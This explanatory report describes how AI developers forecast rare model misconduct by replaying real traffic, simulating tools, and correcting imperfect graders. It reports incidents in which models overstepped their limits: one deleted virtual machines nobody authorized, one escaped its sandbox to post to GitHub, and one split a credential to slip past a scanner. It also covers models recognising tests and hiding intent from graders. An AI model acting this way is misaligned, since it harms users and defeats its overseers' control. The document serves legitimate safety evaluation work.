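The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a web search run today returns different pages from the one a user ran in January, and a replay may lack failures that are routine in a live product. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues points to a small sign of this, suggesting that models mention being tested when a tool throws an error or something else unexpected happens, and that this is why such mentions are rarer in the replay than in live use.

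If the diagnosis is correct, better engineering should remove the worst errors, but so far the claim is based on one release. The 2.5× limit applies to a period of three and a half months in which ChatGPT's users and tools changed only gradually. Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change, such as the release of a model with an entirely new ability.

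A developer can't measure 5.4 → 5.4 before release, because GPT-5.4 has no traffic yet. It can measure 5.2 → 5.2, though, and compare the result with GPT-5.2's live rate. If the replay distorts both models equally, multiplying the forecast by that ratio should correct it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(5.4 \to 5.2) \times \frac{r(5.2)}{r(5.2 \to 5.2)}$$

The published figures appear to include the rates needed for this correction for nine kinds of forbidden content. GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56.0 of every 100,000 live replies and 37.6 of every 100,000 simulated ones. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, which is closer to the live rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the correction lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, which is further from the live rate of 11.4. Of the nine forecasts, four move closer to the live rate, four move further away and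 one stays about as close. The replay's bias therefore doesn't seem to carry over reliably from one model to the next, at least for these behaviors, and a developer who corrected for it automatically would have gained little.

### Use in OpenAI's release decisions

OpenAI says it has used the method to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform release decisions. In the GPT-5.4 system card, the method was a pilot, intended mainly to detect serious deterioration. OpenAI concluded from the forecasts that very large increases in misconduct were unlikely.

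That was correct for most behaviors, but not for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage harmful dependency or manipulate the user. The card's forecast was 9.6 cases per 100,000, down from 16.2 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had also tested the model in long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke this behavior, and the share of acceptable replies rose from 95.3% to 98.5%. Although these two quite different kinds of test both indicated an improvement, the rate in the traffic that Williams and colleagues later graded was 32.1 per 100,000, about two and a half times their figure for GPT-5.2. The cause isn't clear from the published figures. GPT-5.4 may have behaved differently in the product, or it may have attracted more users who were inclined to depend on it.

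In the GPT-5.5 system card, published seven weeks after GPT-5.4's, OpenAI calls the pipeline "still experimental". Readers can at least use the card's comparison of live and replayed rates for GPT-5.4 to judge how large the environment error was for that model before deciding how much to trust the forecast for GPT-5.5.

By September 2026, OpenAI was also using the method to compare models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having each continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The replay can be less realistic for this kind of comparison than for a forecast. If the simulated environment makes such actions half as common for both models, each rate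 will be wrong by a factor of two, but the ratio between them will still be right.

The ratio can still be misleading if the replay affects one model more than the other. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

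## Replaying work that uses tools

To replay a chat, a developer mainly needs the old conversation and the new model. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent acts through *tool calls* (requests to run a command, edit a file or contact another service), and the result of each call affects what it does next. Williams and colleagues say that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of these calls. An unrealistic environment had already caused their largest errors in forecasting ChatGPT's behavior, and an agent depends on its environment far more than a chatbot does.

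### Why an agent can't repeat old work on live systems

Suppose a developer asked an agent in March why a company's login page was failing. A faithful replay with a new model in June would need the code, the server's error logs and any web pages the agent consulted, all as they were in March. By June someone has probably fixed the bug, so the same commands would return different results and the new model would face a different task.

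Replaying tool use on live systems could also do real damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user had authorized the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed active processes and force-removed working copies of code.

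Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by having another language model, the *tool simulator*, write the result that each call would have returned. If the candidate model calls a tool to delete a virtual machine, the simulator can report success while the real machine keeps running. Earlier researchers had tested agents in a similar way. But without further information, the simulator's version of a file or log is a guess, and the candidate then responds to that guess.

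### The simulator's four aids

To reduce the guessing, Williams and colleagues give the simulator four sources of information.

The *original trajectory* is the record of what happened when the old model did the work. If the new model makes an identical call, the simulator can return the recorded result. If the call is only similar, the simulator can adapt that result. The record also preserves temporary failures, such as a service that didn't respond. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misconduct, so a simulation in which every tool worked would probably make the model look better than it is. The record becomes less useful once the new model takes a different approach from the old one.

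The *code repository* helps the simulator respond when the new model takes an approach that the old one didn't. The simulator gets a copy of the project's files as of the commit (saved version) in use at the time of the conversation, plus any files that the developer hadn't yet put under version control. The copy sits in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. If the new model runs a test that the old one never ran, the simulator can run the command there and return the actual output. This works only for commands that don't need the network or other outside systems.

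For other calls, the simulator can search a database of tool calls and their results from other conversations. In the login example, the database might show what the server's error logs usually look like, but not what they contained on that day in March.

*Read-only network access* lets the simulator consult live services without changing them. It can look up a document, although it may find a newer version than the one the old model saw. If the candidate tries to send a message or delete a database, the simulator still has to invent the result.

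### Telling real work from simulated work

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 then redid the final turn, meaning everything the agent did after the last user message, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A *discriminator*, also based on GPT-5.4, received the shared beginning and both versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. A discriminator guessing at random would pick the simulated version half the time.

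Without the aids, the discriminator took the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, the share was 49.5%. Each aid appeared to help by itself, and combining them helped more. OpenAI had reported a similar test of a simpler simulator in the GPT-5.5 system card, and OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Aids | Discriminator | Simulated version taken for the real one |
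|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026 | Original trajectory and code | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, June 2026 | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, June 2026 | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 system card, July 2026 | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |

The lower figure in July may mean that a stronger discriminator detected flaws that GPT-5.4 had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol's way of working may also have differed more from the original. Either way, the 49.5% partly reflects the choice of discriminator. The researchers had AI agents alternately improve the instructions for the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, which tuned the simulator to fool that particular discriminator.

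Even a perfect discriminator could miss an error that ruins the forecast for a rare behavior. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real runs and never in simulated ones, and the runs are otherwise indistinguishable. The simulation would then estimate the rate of harm as zero. The discriminator can identify the real run in the 0.1% of pairs where the harm appears and has to guess in the rest, so it will be right 50.05% of the time. Detecting that difference from 50% with any confidence would take about four million pairs.

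An average near 50% can also hide large flaws that offset each other. If half the pairs involve the network and half involve only local files, a discriminator that picks the simulated version in 30% of the network pairs and 69% of the local ones would average 49.5%. It could be detecting fake results in the network pairs and picking simulated work in the local ones because that work is unnaturally tidy.

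The candidate model may also notice cues that the discriminator misses, because it can probe the environment while it works and the discriminator only compares two finished records. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated far more often than the reasoning in the original work.

A simulator that fails the discriminator test may still produce good forecasts. For example, it might format dates oddly, which would let the discriminator identify it every time without affecting whether the agent misbehaves.

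### Comparing the rates themselves

A developer can check more directly by having a model redo its own past work and measuring the environment error, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 continued its own coding trajectories, the rates of misconduct matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This check measures how often a behavior occurs, which is what the developer wants to forecast, and it could reveal that a simulator had eliminated a behavior even if the discriminator test did not reveal it.

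How much reassurance "within error bars" gives depends on the number of cases. For its ChatGPT replays, OpenAI published an approximation of how far two measured rates can differ by chance. If the true rates are equal and the evaluator finds $k_{\text{live}}$ cases in the real work and $k_{\text{sim}}$ in the simulation, the larger rate divided by the smaller will be below $F$ about 90% of the time, where

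$$F = \exp\left(1.645 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{k_{\text{live}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{sim}}}}\right)$$

With 100 cases on each side, $F$ is about 1.26, so the check would detect most errors of a factor of 1.5 or more. Severe misconduct is much rarer. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated that both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached the second-highest of its severity levels in 0.01% of replayed turns. At that rate, 120,000 trajectories would contain about 12 cases, and the counts in two samples of that size could easily differ by a factor of two by chance. A simulator that produced severe misconduct at half the real rate would therefore pass the check more often than not.

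The check also probably makes the simulator look more accurate than it would be with a new model. A model that redoes its own work is likely to repeat many of its earlier tool calls, and the original trajectory contains the exact answers to those calls. A new model will more often make calls that aren't in the record.

A new model can behave very differently from its predecessors. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experimental model that was told to post the results of a coding benchmark only to Slack, while the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it from outside systems, then found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up, so their trajectories would have contained nothing about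 that weakness. Unless the simulator's container happened to reproduce it, the simulator would have had to invent a way out or reject every attempt.

For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same prefixes, and a monitoring model graded the final turn. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This agreement supports the estimated change between models more than either model's rate. Some of the prefixes came from staff who were already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate wasn't purely a forecast.

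Replaying the same work with two models can also help developers see what changed. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI grouped the flagged trajectories by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on which code it could change, and to act when the user had only asked a question. Developers can use such findings to guide training even if the simulated rates are somewhat wrong.

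### Turns, tasks and hours

The choice of unit matters even more for agents than for chat, because one turn might be a one-line answer or a whole day's work. Suppose that most of the tasks people give an agent take five minutes, a few take ten hours, and the agent causes harm about once per 1,000 hours of work (all invented figures):

| | Five-minute tasks | Ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 90% | 10% |
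| Share of the agent's working hours | 7% | 93% |
| Chance of harm in one task | 0.008% | 1.0% |

A random sample of tasks would consist mostly of five-minute ones, but 93% of the harm would occur in the ten-hour ones. Sampling random hours of work instead would concentrate the test on the ten-hour tasks. The average chance of harm per task is about 0.11%, which doesn't describe either kind of task well.

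Rates per hour can also mislead when a developer compares models. If a new model works three times as long on each task as its predecessor but causes harm at the same hourly rate, people who give it the same tasks will see about three times as many incidents. This could matter in practice, since OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence contributed to its higher rate of misconduct. A faster model also makes more tool calls per hour, so an hour isn't a fixed amount of work. The most useful report would probably give the failure rate per task for several ranges of task length, along with each range's share of use.

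Short tasks also don't reliably predict what happens in long ones. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. If the invented agent's hourly risk rose tenfold after the eighth hour, the chance of harm in a ten-hour task would be about 2.8% instead of 1.0%, and testing it on five-minute tasks would not reveal the difference, however many were run.

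In its statement of July 20, 2026, OpenAI wrote that an evaluation should "reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". Horizon length means how long the agent works on its own. OpenAI also explained why sampling single actions isn't enough. In one case, a scanner blocked the experimental model because its code contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. An evaluator who graded one randomly chosen step might have found nothing wrong with it.

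But grading whole tasks makes accurate simulation harder. If each simulated tool result has a 1% chance of containing a noticeable mistake, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a task with 10 calls and 87% in a task with 200. A simulator is therefore least likely to faithfully reproduce the long tasks, which contribute most of the harm in the example.

OpenAI only partly followed its own principle when it responded to the experimental model's misconduct. It built adversarial tests from failures it had observed, which makes the tests more realistic but not representative of ordinary use. It also replayed a small set of past environments in which the model had misbehaved, adding a new monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the work. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed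 to be of low severity. Because OpenAI selected cases with known failures, the result is evidence about the monitor and not about how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI also notes that the model might not repeat the same misconduct in each replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. An evaluator would need to run each case several times, with and without the safeguards, to tell whether the safeguards prevented a failure or it just didn't recur.

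## Estimating rare behaviors with imperfect graders

In OpenAI's replays of coding work, the second-highest level of misconduct appeared in about 1 turn in 10,000, and worse failures are presumably rarer. At rates this low, a random sample may contain only a few cases or none, and a grader that is almost always right may still make more mistakes than there are real failures.

### What a random sample can detect

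The formula for a user's chance of meeting at least one failure also gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one. At a true rate of 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 replies contains three cases on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If a sample of $n$ replies contains no cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. A sample of one million conversations has under a 10% chance of including a disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations.

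Measuring a rate takes far more data than finding one case. The standard error of a rate based on $k$ cases is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the rate, which is nearly 60% of the rate with three cases and 10% with 100. At a rate of 0.003%, an evaluator would need 3.3 million replies to expect 100 cases, almost five times the largest sample in the ChatGPT study.

Small counts also make ratios unstable. Williams and colleagues use *Jeffreys smoothing*, which turns $K$ cases in $N$ replies into the estimate

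$$\frac{K + \frac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

In Bayesian terms, this estimate is the expected rate after seeing the data, given a standard prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The added half changes the estimate by 2.5% when there are 20 cases, but it is the whole estimate when there are none. Zero cases in 200,000 replies becomes 0.25 per 100,000, and zero in two million becomes 0.025, so a multiplicative error calculated from a sample with no cases depends mostly on the sample's size. One of the largest changes in the study has a related problem. Extremist content rose 17.9-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but the starting rate was 0.1 per 100,000, or one case in a million replies. The rise may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

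New kinds of misconduct have no grader yet, and an audit could easily overlook a single case. The registered threshold of 0.00286%, or 2.86 per 100,000, depends heavily on the assumption that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000. The same sample would support a threshold of 0.76 per 100,000 if one case were enough to detect a new kind, and 18 per 100,000 if detection took 100 cases. The audit's one known success, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was probably common enough to exceed all three thresholds.

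### Oversampling risky prompts

An evaluator can estimate a rare behavior more precisely from a fixed number of graded replies by sampling risky prompts more often, then giving them less weight to compensate. A lightweight classifier first sorts the traffic into risky and ordinary prompts. Because the evaluator sets the sampling rates, they know the weights exactly, which is rarely true when reweighting an existing test set. Williams and colleagues mention this approach as a possible extension of their method.

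Suppose a model fails on 10 of every 100,000 replies. The classifier labels 1% of traffic risky, and that 1% contains 80% of the failures. With a budget of 100,000 graded replies, the standard error depends on how the evaluator divides them (the numbers are invented):

| Share of graded replies from risky prompts | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1%, as in traffic | 3.2 |
| 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
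| 80% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 6.3 |

The best split makes each group's sample proportional to $D(k) \times \sqrt{p_k(1 - p_k)}$, its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here that puts 17% of the sample in the risky group, and a simple random sample would need about 350,000 replies to be as precise. Putting much more of the sample in the risky group makes the estimate less precise. At 95%, only 5,000 ordinary replies are left to represent 99% of traffic. About nine times in ten, those replies contain no failures and the estimate is about 8 per 100,000. The rest of the time, they usually contain one failure, which raises the estimate to about 28 per 100,000.

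*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling for rule-breaking comments on online platforms. People judge every sampled comment, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, as long as some comments are sampled from every group, including the ones that look harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds a safeguard by flagging estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted cases.

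### Prompts that fail once in thousands of tries

Oversampling helps when the dangerous prompts are rare. A failure can also be rare because the model goes wrong on a given prompt only once in thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without tricks to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely reply. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

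Generating 10,000 replies per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues estimate each prompt's failure probability with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They create the copy by adding the average difference between the model's internal activity on unsafe and safe examples as it writes. To correct for how often the copy misbehaves, they weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would. For example, a reply that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the original counts as one thousandth of a case.

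The results matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a probability of around 1 in 10,000 took about 500 replies. With ordinary sampling, that many replies would have only a 5% chance of including even one case. The method also worked on small sets of harmless questions that invited flattery or made-up facts.

Rewording a request could change its failure probability enormously. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an estimated failure probability of 5 in a trillion on one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 on a rewrite that asked for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender". The lower estimate is unreliable because 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to check it, and the unsafe copy may not have produced other harmful answers that the original model could give. The higher estimate is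 large enough to verify, and further sampling did produce harmful replies to the riskiest rewrites. Testing only one wording of each request could therefore badly mislead an evaluator.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators of commercial systems can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering. They chose prompts with a noticeable chance of failure so they could check the results, and left estimates for ordinary use to future work.

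### Extrapolating to the worst prompts

A service that receives a million requests will probably meet some that are riskier than anything in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much riskier. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behavior its *elicitation probability*, $p$, and convert it to a score:

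$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The predicted probability is then about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could predict a serious problem before any test prompt had produced a bad reply.

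To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the others were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

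Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a developer can calculate that without generating any replies. But a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words. A smaller test generated replies and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

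The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Even a perfect forecast would only give the risk from $n$ requests of a particular kind. A developer would still need the usage distribution to know how quickly $n$ such requests arrive.

### Outputs too rare to find

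*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a narrower problem with a checkable answer. It asks how often a model will choose one particular token next when given inputs from a defined distribution, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. The models always choose their most likely token, so only the inputs are random. The target probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, and Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

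One approach searches for inputs that trigger the target output and weights them by how likely they were to occur. Another, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal state on random inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the target output. Searching for triggers worked better in the experiments, but it fails when triggers are too hard to find. Extrapolation can still give an estimate then because it doesn't need a trigger, although it wrongly treats the two parts of each state as independent.

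These models had at most four layers, and producing a single token is much simpler than carrying out a harmful plan. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also criticize the scoring. Many of the estimates were zero, which the original scoring rule can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which no developer would have. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule that accepts zeros and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their own method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could score better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

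In the newest work, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. They break this rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce replies above some length, 10% of those exceed a greater length, and so on for four steps, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. But the researchers built the prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. Estimating those rates would require applying one of these methods to prompts drawn from traffic, which Jones and colleagues suggest but none of these studies did.

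### When false alarms outnumber failures

Every method so far needs a grader to decide which replies are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000, and a grader detects 90% of failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless replies (its *false-positive rate*). Among 100,000 replies, it flags nine failures and about 50 harmless replies. The measured rate of 59 per 100,000 is almost six times the true rate, and 85% of the flags are wrong. If 2% of replies were failures, 97% of the same grader's flags would be right.

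The flagged share depends on the grader's errors in the same way that a topic's measured share of traffic depends on a classifier's. Solving that earlier formula for the true rate $\theta$ gives the correction

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of replies flagged, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-positive rate.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders, and *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in models, uses it under the name "adjusted count". In the example, the correction recovers the true rate if the evaluator knows $s$ and $f$ exactly. Small mistakes in the two have very different effects:

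| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 10.0 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 11.3 |
| 90% | 0.04% | 21.1 |
| 90% | 0.06% | −1.1 |

An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity changes the estimate by about an eighth, while an error of only 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate doubles it or makes it negative. This is because the numerator is 59 minus 50, so any error in the 50 carries over almost unchanged to the much smaller result.

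People would have to check about 200,000 harmless replies to get the standard error of the false-positive rate down to 0.005 percentage points, and the corrected rate would still be uncertain by more than half. Calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to find similar comments in scientific reviews, estimates a false-positive rate of 3.2% from three mistakes in 94 cases. It sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged share is lower than that. This is tolerable for something common, but it would give an estimate of zero for any behavior as rare as the one in the example.

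*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as $1/J^2$, where $J$ is the denominator $s - f$. Checking $J$ can therefore help identify weak graders, but it gives no protection here because $J$ is 0.90, which looks acceptable.

Having people check only the flagged replies takes less work. They would read 59 replies and confirm nine. Dividing nine by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 true cases, without needing the false-positive rate. The obstacle is privacy, because someone has to read those conversations. Reviewers may also disagree about which replies to confirm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that false positives in content moderation are usually borderline rather than plainly harmless.

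Checking flagged replies doesn't reveal the problems a grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines graders of customer-facing agents that detected only about a fifth of the known problem patterns. It points out that when a grader flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate, because there is nothing to scale up. An evaluator who knew from human labels that the grader's sensitivity was 20% could still set an upper limit. Zero flags in 100,000 replies would put the rate below about 15 per 100,000, compared with 3 per 100,000 for a grader that missed nothing. Without those labels, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had no problems or the grader had failed to detect them.

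False positives can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a replay produces a behavior at half its true rate of 10 per 100,000, the grader in the example flags 54.5 per 100,000 simulated replies and 59 per 100,000 live ones. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of 1.08 instead of 2. Williams and colleagues report their graders' raw output, so this could affect their results, but their lowest rates limit the size of the effect. Their self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 live GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-positive rate can hardly exceed 0.004%, though most of those flags could still be false.

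### Graders that read the model's reasoning

When OpenAI's graders check for dishonesty and other misaligned behavior, they also read the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. Some of these behaviors can't be defined without that reasoning. For example, only the reasoning distinguishes a fabricated fact from an honest mistake.

The measured rate therefore depends on what the model writes down. If a new model recorded its doubts half as often but fabricated just as much, the grader's sensitivity would fall by half, and so would the measured rate, apart from false positives. A developer could mistake this drop for a decline in fabrication. To correct for it, the developer would need to re-estimate the grader's sensitivity on the new model. Human labelers couldn't easily provide that estimate, because they can't detect unwritten intentions any better than the grader can.

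Williams and colleagues think that a model's written reasoning generally reveals its intent today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide what they intend. They also tested graders that could not see the reasoning, using replies to publicly available conversations. For misaligned behaviors, the average forecast error was 3.1× without the reasoning and 2.5× with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Graders that see only the reply may be adequate for behaviors visible there, such as claiming to have personal experience of the physical world, but they are a poor substitute for graders that also see the reasoning when the same words could be a lie or a mistake.

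## Using public conversations when private logs are closed

Academics, government institutes and independent auditors usually can't see a commercial model's reasoning or its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, say that privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing these conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, say that companies also withhold them for competitive reasons, and that running a rival chat service costs more than most researchers can afford. Anthropic's 2026 pilot answered outside groups' questions about Claude conversations but gave them no transcripts, so the groups couldn't replay the conversations with another model.

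Outsiders can instead replay conversations that people have agreed to make public. How well this works depends on how closely those conversations resemble private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll could compare the two directly because they work at OpenAI.

### Who contributed to the public datasets

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. About three-quarters used GPT-3.5.

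Zhao and colleagues warn that many users probably worked in technology or came from the Reddit communities where people had posted the link. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make on a registered account. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, most of them for sexual content. Just 211 users sent one prompt, designed to get around the model's restrictions, a total of 3,903 times. If each use was in a separate conversation, this prompt would account for about 375 of every 100,000 conversations, more than the live rate of any misconduct that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4. A new model's rate of forbidden sexual content on WildChat could therefore depend heavily on how it handles a few copied prompts.

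Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on their free website, where visitors agreed to publication by accepting the terms of use. The dataset contains a million conversations with 25 models, nearly half of them with Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. The researchers say that most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and that scripts may have submitted some of the near-identical prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. It is therefore doubtful that the dataset represents ordinary use, and a model given these prompts might also be more likely to suspect a test.

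The two datasets also differ in content. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, shows that WildChat has a cluster of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster about chemistry.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger release of WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. These are some of the topic shares for people active on ten days or fewer:

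| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat users as a whole were most similar to Bing Copilot's heaviest users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use and caution against treating it as if it did. But Bing Copilot is also unusual because it belongs to a search engine, and about half or more of its requests were simple factual lookups. WildChat could therefore be closer to ChatGPT's traffic than to Bing Copilot's.

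More recent conversations are available, but they were selected in other ways. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots published through share links, up to October 2025. These users didn't know while typing that researchers would read their messages, but they probably shared few dull or embarrassing conversations. *@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 threads in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied publicly to people on X. If a model misbehaved more on one of these datasets than on another, the cause would be hard to identify. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, notes that the two differ in collection method, geography and model version all at once.

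### Forecasts from WildChat against live rates

Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply for every conversation: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misconduct. They then compared the results with each model's misconduct rates in live use, estimated from at least roughly 200,000 conversations per model.

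For 95% of the forecasts, the live rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies is therefore compatible with a live rate from about 2 to 220. The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 in the earlier study that replayed recent private conversations. WildChat can help separate common failures from rare ones, but a single forecast from it is very imprecise.

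Some of the error is due to chance. GPT-5.4's live rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so even a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about four cases. An estimate from that sample would be off by a factor of two or more about 15% of the time.

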